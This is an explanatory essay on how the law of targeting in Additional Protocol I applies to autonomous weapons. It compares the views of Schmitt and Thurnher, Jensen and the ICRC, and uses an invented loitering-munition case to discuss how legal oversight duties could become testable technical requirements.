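# From the Law of Targeting to Technical Requirements for Overseeing Autonomous Weapons

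## The duties of attackers and commanders, and what an oversight requirement is

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Its main written rules on choosing and attacking targets date from 1977, when a diplomatic conference adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The drafters wrote those rules for human planners, commanders and soldiers, but some weapons now do part of the choosing. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires without operator input during the engagement. The United States Navy developed it, and more than twenty other states have adopted it. States have so far used such weapons mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, but machine learning is expanding the range of both targets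 and places, as Sari explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

The law of armed conflict does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but states have agreed that it covers them. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss the subject in Geneva, reaffirmed this in 2019. It is still unsettled how far engineers can use the existing duties of attackers and commanders as a specification, and how far testers can check the result.

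### Whom the rules bind

According to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the Protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. So two well-known autonomous weapons, the American Phalanx and the Israeli Harpy, come from countries that are not parties to the treaty.

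Customary law fills part of the gap. It consists of rules that states consistently follow and accept as binding, whether or not they have signed a treaty. The 1977 conference aimed both to reaffirm existing law and to develop it, as Sandoz notes in *Commentary*. A provision that restates custom binds every state, while one that creates new law binds only the parties. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the drafts for the conference, has published a study of customary law with a numbered rule for each of the main precautions in attack. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, compared the treaty articles with the customary rules and found counterparts for distinction, indiscriminate attack, proportionality and precautions. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* has its own list of feasible precautions for confirming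 a target. A state outside the treaty still has more room to argue about the exact content of a rule than one that has signed it.

### Lawful targets

Article 48 contains the basic rule, called distinction. Parties must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 49 defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence, so firing a purely defensive gun counts as an attack.

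Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The article gives two examples. One is bombarding a town as if several separate military objectives in it were a single target. The other is an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to "the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The prohibition on this second kind of attack is known as the proportionality rule.

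Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank or a warship contributes by nature. Other objects contribute only temporarily, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives as examples a hotel that temporarily houses troops, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers to the front. When the army returns the vehicle, it becomes a civilian object again, even though it looks the same.

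If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) is narrower because it covers only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is serving the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Article 52(3) does not expressly cover an object of unknown type, such as a shape on a sensor that could be a lorry or a missile launcher. Neither provision specifies how much doubt triggers these duties, and military manuals differ on this.

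### Precautions in attack

Article 57 sets out what attackers must do before and during an attack. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects in the conduct of military operations. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this paragraph has legal force of its own, although readers often take it for a preamble. On this reading, "military operations" include troop movements and manoeuvres before any combat, whereas the next paragraph applies only to attacks. The duty would therefore already apply while a unit is moving a weapon into position.

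Article 57(2)(a)(i) places a duty of verification on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection and that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit attacking it. For Quéguiner, this means gathering information, assessing it and passing it on quickly, using the most effective means reasonably available. No party has to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. But an attacker in doubt must seek more information before launching, and bombing on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction. Quéguiner gives the example of Iraq in 2003, where American forces attacked buildings because they had evidence that a senior Iraqi figure was inside. Some of that evidence came from intercepted satellite phones, and tracing a phone does not necessarily locate its owner.

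**Choice of weapon and tactics.** Under Article 57(2)(a)(ii), the same people must take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to civilians. One commentary read this as covering only accurate bombing in densely populated areas, which Quéguiner considers much too restrictive. The ICRC applies the clause to the decision to use an autonomous weapon at all, so the attacker may have to choose another weapon if it is feasible to use and would reduce civilian harm.

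The proportionality rule in Article 57(2)(a)(iii) obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if they should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. The rule does not include the word "feasible". It also provides no unit for comparing a dead civilian with a destroyed radar, and no ratio at which harm becomes excessive.

**Cancelling or suspending.** Circumstances can change after the decision to attack, and the original observations may have been wrong. Article 57(2)(b) therefore requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended "if it becomes apparent" that the objective is not military, that it has special protection or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The clause does not specify who must act. The drafters separated it from the duties of planners and deciders because they were thinking of the people carrying out the attack, who may see what the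 planners could not. The clause also omits the word "feasible", although the ICRC summarises the rule as "doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack". Whether the duty is limited to what is feasible could matter a good deal for a weapon that nobody can recall.

Article 57 also requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. When they can choose between objectives that offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the other rules of law that apply there.

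### Feasibility, and why a mistake is not always a breach

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain, Canada, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, among others, declared this when they ratified the Protocol, and several weapons treaties contain the same definition. The military considerations include the danger to soldiers who would have to go and look, the weapons available, and competing demands for surveillance aircraft. The standard therefore varies with a force's resources. Each force has to do its best with what it has, which may include using an idle drone overhead for a second look.

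Lawyers distinguish duties of result from duties of conduct. A courier who guarantees delivery by Friday owes a result, while a doctor owes competent treatment, and a patient's death does not by itself show that the doctor fell short. The duty to verify targets is a duty of conduct, and the drafting history leaves little doubt that states intended this. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered two versions, one in which planners "shall ensure" that their targets have been properly identified as military ones, and one in which they "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it.

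The British delegation preferred the softer version because "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation that no commander could realistically meet. Belgium's delegate classed precautions as obligations of means, which civil-law systems distinguish from obligations of result. Government experts had complained in 1971 that commanders often lack the information to be certain of a target's character. The conference dropped "shall ensure" and adopted wording based on feasibility, as Sari recounts from the official records.

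Because of this choice, a strike's outcome does not in itself prove that the attacker breached or met the verification duty, even if civilians die or an unchecked target turns out to be a tank. Engineering specifications, by contrast, usually set a required outcome and a tolerated failure rate. If a weapon picks the right kind of vehicle in 97 of 100 trials, a commander can use that figure to judge what to expect, which is legally relevant, but it does not establish whether the commander did everything feasible about the other three.

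The drafters also left the details to the armed forces. The ICRC told the conference that it had proposed flexible wording so that the parties could make the rule more precise themselves, based on how they organise their forces and which troops they send. Writing a technical requirement for target verification helps make the rule more precise.

### Commanders

Article 87 requires states to impose duties on their military commanders. Commanders must prevent breaches by the forces under their command and other persons under their control and, where necessary, suppress and report those breaches. They must make sure their subordinates know the rules. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take the steps necessary to prevent it. If they have already committed one, disciplinary or criminal proceedings may have to follow.

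Under Article 86(2), a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors of responsibility if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that it was happening or about to happen, and they did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. This rule is the treaty basis of command responsibility. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court contains a separate version for criminal trials.

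Both articles presuppose human subordinates. A munition is not a member of the armed forces, and nobody can teach it its obligations or discipline it. If it strikes the wrong vehicle, Articles 86 and 87 apply through the people involved, such as the operator who activated it or the officer who had read reports of earlier errors. Article 36 also requires states parties to determine, before any commander receives a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

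### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The United States Defense Department uses essentially this definition, and the ICRC's is very close. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and find it among governments, campaign groups and scholars on both sides of the debate, though no definition is generally accepted.

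According to the ICRC, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals. The weapon compares the readings with a target profile, which is a stored description of a type of target, and a match triggers the use of force. The profile stands in for the target, much as the satellite phone stood in for its owner. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and a landmine that explodes under a certain weight fits the definition. According to Bruun and colleagues, these weapons have in common that the people who configure and deploy them will not necessarily know the exact target, place, time or circumstances of the strike.

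Some find the definition too broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that, read literally, it covers combat dogs and the "bat bombs" of the Second World War. A very narrow definition has worse problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that Britain possessed no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition mainly serves a political aim. In Geneva, the chair's draft of 5 June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, and delegations have argued over each verb.

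Decision-support software falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because it applies no force itself, though it may sift intelligence and propose or rank targets. Autonomous weapons do apply force, so the law on weapons covers them, including the duty of legal review. A headquarters can also use large amounts of data and computing power to select a target, whereas a weapon in flight has only its own sensors and processor. Sari therefore expects autonomous weapons to perform only the last parts of target selection for the foreseeable future.

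A missile fired at a preselected target is not an autonomous weapon either, even if it steers itself the whole way. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The June 2026 draft likewise excludes systems where the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group. The distinction can be slight. Lundgren and Wood count anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions, as autonomous weapons under the standard view. But if the crew has already picked out one particular radar, the same kind of missile looks much more like an ordinary guided weapon.

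Writers on the subject also classify weapons by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" of finding and striking a target:

- With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot strike until a person has chosen the target or approved that strike.
- With a human *on the loop*, the weapon goes ahead by default, but a person supervises it and can override it.
- With the human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation.

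Weapons with a human on or out of the loop are autonomous under the definition above, and the American text expressly includes those with a supervising operator. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons currently have real-time human supervision, and many are fixed in place. The labels don't indicate how much time or information the operator has. An operator is on the loop whether they have forty seconds and a clear picture or half a second and a frozen screen. A weapon's label can also change in mid-flight if an enemy jams its radio link.

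### What makes a requirement testable

An oversight requirement is a statement of what a system, its operator or its organisation must be able to do, in a form that lets a test show whether they can do it. Compare two invented sentences:

- The operator shall take care to stop attacks on civilian vehicles.
- With a two-second delay on the video link, a trained operator who orders a stop at least fifteen seconds before impact shall prevent the impact in at least 95 of 100 trials.

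Two honest inspectors could watch the same exercise and disagree about whether an operator had met the "take care" sentence, so no test could settle it. The longer sentence gives a condition (the delay, the training, the fifteen seconds), a measurable quantity (the number of impacts prevented) and a pass mark (95), so inspectors with the same trial results would have to reach the same verdict.

The law does not set any of these numbers. Somebody has to choose and defend them, including the number of trials. If the true success rate were only 90 percent, the operator and weapon would still pass this test by luck about 6 percent of the time. More trials would lower that risk but cost more.

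Some treaties on particular weapons do contain measurable rules. The Hague convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines prohibits unanchored mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. A century later, the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempted certain weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, which an inspector can count, and each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism. In both cases, the negotiators regulated a design feature that would make indiscriminate effects less likely, rather than trying to measure whether a given attack was indiscriminate. The ICRC cites both treaties as precedents for limits on autonomous weapons.

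A requirement can also be testable and still leave out a skill the operator needs. In the trials above, somebody tells the operator when to order a stop, or the operator already knows what to look for. An operator could pass all of them and still fail, in combat, to notice that the vehicle on the screen is a lorry.

### An invented case

Suppose an armed force has a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensors detect an object matching its target profile, then dives onto that object. The crew sends it to search a 10 km by 10 km square for enemy air-defence vehicles for up to two hours. The profile describes a type of vehicle, and nobody has picked out a particular one beforehand. Civilian lorries are using the roads inside the square.

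## The view that a tested weapon and an informed commander satisfy the law

The crew in that example will not look at a vehicle before the munition dives onto it. Some military lawyers and governments do not consider that alone unlawful. In their view, targeting law limits what attackers may strike and sets how much care they must take, but does not specify when a person must exercise judgement. They argue that a commander can take the required care before launch by choosing a weapon with known performance and sending it only where that performance is good enough.

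*Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) is the best-known statement of this view. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the United States Naval War College. They were answering a 2012 report in which Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons because it thought they could never meet legal standards.

### A lawful weapon and a lawful use

Schmitt and Thurnher accuse Human Rights Watch of merging two separate bodies of rules. Some rules prohibit a weapon whatever its target, so biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops. Other rules govern how people use weapons that are lawful in themselves, such as the rule that makes it a crime to shoot a prisoner with a rifle.

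Apart from treaties that ban particular weapons, the law treats a weapon as unlawful in itself on only three grounds. The first is that it causes combatants unnecessary suffering. Autonomy makes no difference here, because this ground depends on the injury and not on how the weapon selects its target. The other two are that users cannot direct the weapon at a specific military objective, or that they cannot limit its effects, as with a contagious disease.

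Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a weapon fails the test of direction only if it could not strike discriminately in any of the circumstances it is intended for. Their example is the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Firing them towards cities was unlawful because they were too inaccurate to hit the military objectives there reliably, but they could lawfully have struck troops in open desert. By the same reasoning, even a weapon that cannot tell a civilian from a soldier could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, and warships could use one on the high seas far from shipping routes. The weapon would need a limited range or a programmed boundary to keep it in such an area, and arguably a time limit, since few places stay empty of civilians. But an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities would be unlawful in itself if it could not distinguish civilians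 from combatants.

The two authors acknowledge that very few weapons would fail such a test. Nearly all the restraint therefore has to come from the rules on use. They give a road carrying both military and civilian traffic as an example of a place where it would be unlawful to use a weapon that cannot distinguish between the two. The munition in the invented case is searching roads of this kind.

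### Moving the judgement to an earlier moment

Schmitt and Thurnher concede that machines are unlikely, for the foreseeable future, to make the subjective assessments that the law requires, such as whether civilian harm is excessive or whether a precaution is feasible. But they argue that people will still make these assessments, only earlier.

The first occasion is programming. American forces already estimate likely civilian casualties with a method that accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the chance that people are inside. A machine could run that calculation, but the result does not show whether the target is worth the harm, so a person would set a ceiling on civilian casualties in advance for each type of target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that one civilian death for one enemy tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting.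 They want the ceiling to be either very conservative or adjustable, because destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far behind the front.

They treat doubt about a target's identity in a similar way. The software could estimate the probability that a figure is a combatant, lowering it if the figure is the size of a child and raising it if the figure launches a missile. The weapon would not fire when a reasonable human attacker with the same information would hesitate. They admit that such software would be very hard to build.

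On this view, the decisive moment is launch. The commander has to understand the weapon's range, its blast radius and the limits programmed into it, and then decide whether those limits suit the place and day. If they don't, and the commander can't change them, the weapon has to stay behind. After launch, the software only compares sensor readings with the limits, and breaks off the attack or requests instructions when a reading exceeds them. The limits are likened to rules of engagement, which can be stricter than the law. Humans are therefore never really "out of the loop" on this view, and the legal test is whether the commander's decision to use the weapon was reasonable.

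A judgement made at launch can also go out of date. Schmitt and Thurnher say that the longer it has been since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable its use generally becomes. They give no figure for how long is too long. A crew might study the traffic inside the square at dawn and launch at six, but the roads could be full of lorries by eight.

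### Reading Article 57 without a human at the moment of attack

Schmitt and Thurnher keep human judgement but place it earlier. Jensen, a law professor, makes a more radical argument in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (*International Law Studies*, 2020), which is that the rules in Article 57 prescribe an analysis but do not require a human to perform it. On this view, if a machine can one day do the analysis at least as well as a person, the law would allow it.

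Jensen goes through the article clause by clause and finds no mention of human control in the duty to verify targets. The duty to choose means of attack that minimise civilian harm is the same whether armies fight with swords or robots. On proportionality, Jensen draws on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the usual standard, the reasonable military commander, developed historically and could be adapted to machines. Jensen accepts that an autonomous weapon must be able to cancel an attack when the article requires it, using evidence from outside or from its own sensors. Choosing the least dangerous of several similar targets inherently takes judgement, so the weapon would have to be able to make that choice correctly. Jensen wants the legal standard to be the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible".

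The textual argument has some force, because states negotiating in Geneva have never agreed that the law requires a human to select each target. But machine decision-makers did not exist in 1977, so the drafters had no reason to exclude them, and their silence is weak evidence that they would have allowed such machines.

Jensen's conclusion also holds only if the weapon can apply the rules, since a state may not field one that cannot. Jensen relies on legal reviews of new weapons to enforce this condition. Yet Schmitt and Thurnher say that such reviews do not generally assess proportionality or precautions, because both depend on the circumstances of each attack. If the weapon is to do this analysis, reviewers would have to examine judgments they usually leave to the commander.

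### Comparing machines with frightened and tired soldiers

Schmitt and Thurnher insist that the law should not hold machines to a higher standard than people, and people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, believing that it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots looked at two American Black Hawk helicopters from close range over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down.

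Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* collects psychological evidence on why soldiers make such errors. Noise, heat, lack of sleep, fear and doing two things at once all impair their performance. A tank gunner, for example, must identify targets while listening to orders. Soldiers also tend to classify an unknown vehicle as hostile because they expect to meet the enemy. In one set of experiments, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in the hands of others. During the Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles destroyed.

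One of their examples is a real case from Afghanistan. American soldiers saw a group of women cutting grass with metal sickles in an area where attacks had happened before. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers assumed they were men. The soldiers also mistook the sickles for guns, and they killed one woman and injured four. A machine would not have been afraid or exhausted, and because it has no instinct for self-preservation, its designers could have it wait and look longer.

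There is much better evidence about people than about machines. Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that detects weapons with nearly 95 percent accuracy as people walk through a doorway, but that is weak evidence of how well a machine would detect them in a distant field. They acknowledge that no systematic comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons exists, and that judgement is the hardest skill for machines. Their expectation that machines will be free of the soldier's bias towards seeing enemies is too optimistic, because a classifier trained mainly on pictures of military vehicles can have the same bias. A software fault would also recur in every copy of the weapon, while a tired gunner's mistake is usually confined to one tank.

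Their other example, a parked civilian truck, shows where a machine might do better. The attacker has to recognise the object as a vehicle, then as a truck, then as a civilian truck, and finally establish that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. Good sensors help recognise the vehicle, but a tarpaulin may hide the cargo. For cases that a machine cannot judge, Trabucco and Heller suggest letting it attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, agrees that machines could comply with the law better than people, but doubts that armed forces are investing enough in the control mechanisms this would require.

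The comparison matters legally because commanders have a duty to choose means that minimise civilian harm, which Schmitt and Thurnher regard as the key to the whole controversy. If a human-controlled weapon would harm fewer civilians without reducing the chance of success or significantly increasing the risk to its operator, using the autonomous weapon would be unlawful. If the autonomous weapon would do less harm, a ban would leave civilians worse off, and Trabucco and Heller argue that states possessing it would be legally obliged to use it. In both cases the commander needs comparative data, most of which nobody has collected.

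### What engineers would have to deliver

On this view, engineers must give the commander evidence of how the weapon performs and state the conditions in which that evidence holds. The armed force must then make sure the commander knows both. Conroy likewise reads the law as requiring commanders to know enough about how and why a weapon works to answer for using it.

A commander cannot judge the risk of an attack from a munition's performance figures without knowing the conditions of use, such as how many civilian vehicles it will examine. Suppose the munition's software mistakes one civilian lorry in a thousand for an air-defence vehicle, and that its errors are independent. If it examines 30 lorries before finding a real target, the chance that it attacks one of them is about 3 percent. With 300 lorries, the chance rises to about 26 percent for the same software.

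The manufacturer would therefore have to state limits on area, duration, target type and civilian traffic, as well as an error rate. An examiner could also test the commander's knowledge by describing twenty missions, some of them outside the stated limits, and checking which ones the commander refuses. But no limit of this kind would require anyone to look at the vehicle before impact.

### Why its supporters resist a fixed rule on human control

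Their resistance is partly practical. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that a remotely operated aircraft can need scores of people to run it, that an enemy can jam its link, and that combat may become too fast for human operators. A weapon that needs approval for every strike stops being useful when its link fails.

They also object in principle to a fixed rule on human control, because it could forbid a weapon that would have spared civilians. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said in a 2019 speech quoted by Jensen that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". American officials add that no single threshold suits every weapon. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) gives the example of a counter-drone defensive system, which may need less real-time human input than a loitering munition over a city.

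According to the same article, American delegates told the Geneva meetings of March 2025 and March 2026 that existing law does not require fixed standards of control, and that such standards could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 they rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that many delegations considered this too weak to protect civilians. The American position is closer to Schmitt and Thurnher's than to Jensen's. The American delegates accept that the law already requires human judgement on distinction, proportionality and precautions, but do not want a treaty to prescribe its form.

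Russia also says that existing law is sufficient, a position it defended again at the United Nations in October 2025. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes Russia's view that the commander who assigns the mission is accountable, but that each state decides for itself how to exercise control. Russia lists suitable methods, including realistic testing, operator training, limits on targets, area and time, and a means of deactivating the weapon. An engineer could turn much of that list into requirements. But if each state alone chooses its methods, other states have no agreed standard for checking them.

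The war in Ukraine complicates Russia's case. Russian forces have deliberately attacked civilians with drones guided through fibre-optic cable, which an enemy cannot jam. Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025. People controlled the cable-guided drones, so those attacks are not evidence against autonomy, and they support Ney's point that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct. But they also show that a state's own reviews and chain of command do little to protect civilians when its forces choose to break the law.

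### "Those who plan or decide upon an attack"

The view is weakest on the opening words of Article 57(2)(a), "those who plan or decide upon an attack". In 1977 those words could only mean people. If the munition selects a vehicle that nobody has seen, it is hard to say which person decided to attack it. The ICRC holds that the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks must make context-specific judgements. On that reading, the crew cannot leave the choice of vehicle to the munition's software.

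Jensen replies that the phrase covers far more people than the person who fires the weapon. At the diplomatic conference, the Swiss delegation objected that it was unclear and might burden junior officers, and said Switzerland would apply it only to high commands. Several other delegations raised similar concerns, but a very large majority wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat in which junior officers have to decide. Jensen concludes that the duty extends through all levels of command to the officers who send autonomous weapons into battle, and even to the people who develop and approve them, so a human is always responsible.

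Jensen also borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position but can't see it because of bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and never gathers intelligence on the target or analyses the law. Attacks like this are routine, and Ekelhof concludes that control in modern forces is distributed among many people.

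This reply deals fairly well with the worry that nobody would be accountable, although its supporters disagree about how far responsibility extends. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that designers can be held responsible for war crimes only if they built the weapon to commit them.

The reply works less well for verification. The pilot in Ekelhof's example did not see the target, but a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed that particular target beforehand. The loitering munition's crew has checked only a type of vehicle, an area and a two-hour period, and nobody has reviewed the specific vehicle it will hit. Jensen's reply therefore works only if "the objectives to be attacked", which Article 57 tells attackers to verify, can be a class of objects that the weapon has yet to find. The drafting debate that Jensen cites does not settle this, because the delegates were arguing about which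 officers should bear the duty. The answer might make little practical difference on an empty sea, where almost anything matching a warship's profile would be a warship, but on a road full of lorries, a crew that has verified only the class does not know whether the next match will be a lawful target.

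## The view that the law demands human judgement in context and tight limits on use

The ICRC holds that such a crew may not launch if it should expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger a strike, because that would be an indiscriminate attack. It also considers it indiscriminate to launch without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger the weapon. The ICRC set out its reasoning in an October 2025 position paper, which it reissued a few months later with an executive summary. It wants a treaty that bans two kinds of autonomous weapons and restricts where, when and against which targets armed forces may use the rest. Its representative Gisel stressed in August 2026 that it is not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

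### Answering for every possible strike

On this view, the law places duties on states and armed groups, but these are abstract entities, so human beings have to apply it on their behalf. The ICRC accepts that software can do technical work, such as measuring a radar signal. But it holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and whether the software is good enough for the job, and that they remain accountable for both decisions.

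Decisions about whether an attack is lawful depend on context. The advantage of destroying a vehicle changes with the course of the battle, and the harm to civilians depends on who is nearby when the warhead goes off. Someone who fires at a chosen target knows roughly what they will hit, where and when, but the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the object that triggers the strike and probably won't know the time or place.

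The user therefore has to make the legal assessment at activation, because the weapon then needs no further human decision. According to the ICRC, users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must allow for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee between activation and strike. Nobody could do this for a weapon operating across a city for a week. The ICRC concludes that the assessment is possible only under strict constraints that limit the number of potential outcomes.

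The reasoning also depends on what counts as one attack, which is disputed. If a weapon can strike five times, its user may have launched five attacks or only one. The ICRC counts each engagement as a separate attack that begins at activation, while acknowledging that views differ. One of its reasons is that humans must make the assessments and can only make them before activation. Jensen denies that premise, so this reason would not persuade anyone who agrees with Jensen.

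When engagements are counted separately, a commander cannot excuse an unlawful strike on a bus by pointing to four lawful strikes on tanks. The ICRC does allow a force to judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole operation, provided that the operation is finite and has defined limits. For example, a force may do this when it sends loitering munitions against several radars to break up an enemy's air defences.

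"Any and all possible strikes" can't be meant quite literally, because any sensor can err and so no weapon could meet that standard. Elsewhere the ICRC asks that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", but it gives no figure. Testers could therefore establish a munition's chance of striking a civilian lorry on a given mission and still not know whether the ICRC would accept that chance.

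### Targets whose status stays the same

If the user must judge what a weapon may strike two hours before it does so, the target's legal status has to last for those two hours. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. An object that is a military objective only because of its current use can lose that status in the meantime without looking any different to a sensor. An object can also be a military objective because of how the enemy intends to use it, but the ICRC considers the signs of such intentions too varied to put into a standard target profile.

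Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon designed to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of enemy submarine. But one designed to find utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

The ICRC claims only that this restriction lowers the risk. Destroying a tank must still offer a definite military advantage at the time, and destroying an abandoned wreck may offer none. The munition in the invented case would satisfy the restriction, because air-defence vehicles are military by nature, but the restriction would not protect lorries on the same roads if the software mistook them for air-defence vehicles.

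### Why the ICRC would ban weapons that target people

A person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who surrender, or whom wounds or sickness have left defenceless, are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), and nobody may attack them. The ICRC doubts that a weapon matching sensor readings to a general profile could recognise all the ways soldiers become *hors de combat*. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may produce sensor readings much like those of a soldier about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy line to get medical help.

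States don't even agree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France, among others, treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Programmers would therefore have no agreed list of gestures to work from.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack the thief during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain, although a camera would record the same behaviour in both cases.

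The ICRC concludes that it is difficult to envisage realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of legal violations. Using them in large numbers makes the problem worse. A swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury could repeatedly strike soldiers who are already out of the fight and leave nobody alive. Depending on the circumstances, using such a swarm could violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors).

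The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contains treaty language for the ban, which would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and any others whose target profile represents people. The ICRC also gives two reasons for the ban from outside the law of targeting. Police forces might adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire the weapons too.

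This ban would not protect everyone to whom the argument about surrender applies. The crew of an armoured vehicle can also surrender or be wounded, and a munition that recognises only the vehicle will not detect this. The restriction to military objectives by nature does not protect the crew either, since it permits strikes on such vehicles.

### Time, area, civilians and understanding

Limits on duration, area and the number of strikes follow directly from the duty to answer for every outcome. Suppose the munition in the invented case, which makes one mistake per thousand lorries, examines 300 lorries in two hours at a steady rate. Cutting its flight to twelve minutes would reduce the number of lorries examined to 30, and the risk of hitting one from 26 percent to 3 percent. Using more munitions raises the risk. If the crew launched twenty for twelve minutes each, and their errors were independent,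 the chance that at least one would hit a lorry would be about 45 percent.

The ICRC would also limit autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This limit mainly addresses proportionality, because a user who doesn't know where a strike will happen cannot estimate how many civilians it will hurt. Read literally, it would restrict these weapons to the sea, the air, deserts and closed sites, because nearly every inhabited place on land contains civilian objects such as houses or barns.

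For the remaining cases, the ICRC wants users to be able, as far as feasible, to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. If a weapon does not allow this, the ICRC wants it to destroy or neutralise itself.

The other ban covers weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC compares using one to "blind firing", because a person who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a military objective. Users would have to know how the sensors work, what the target profile contains, how the weapon may malfunction and how it reacts to deception. Soldiers already need some of this knowledge. To use a guided bomb well, for example, they must know whether it steers by satellite signals, which an enemy can fake, or by laser, which smoke can block.

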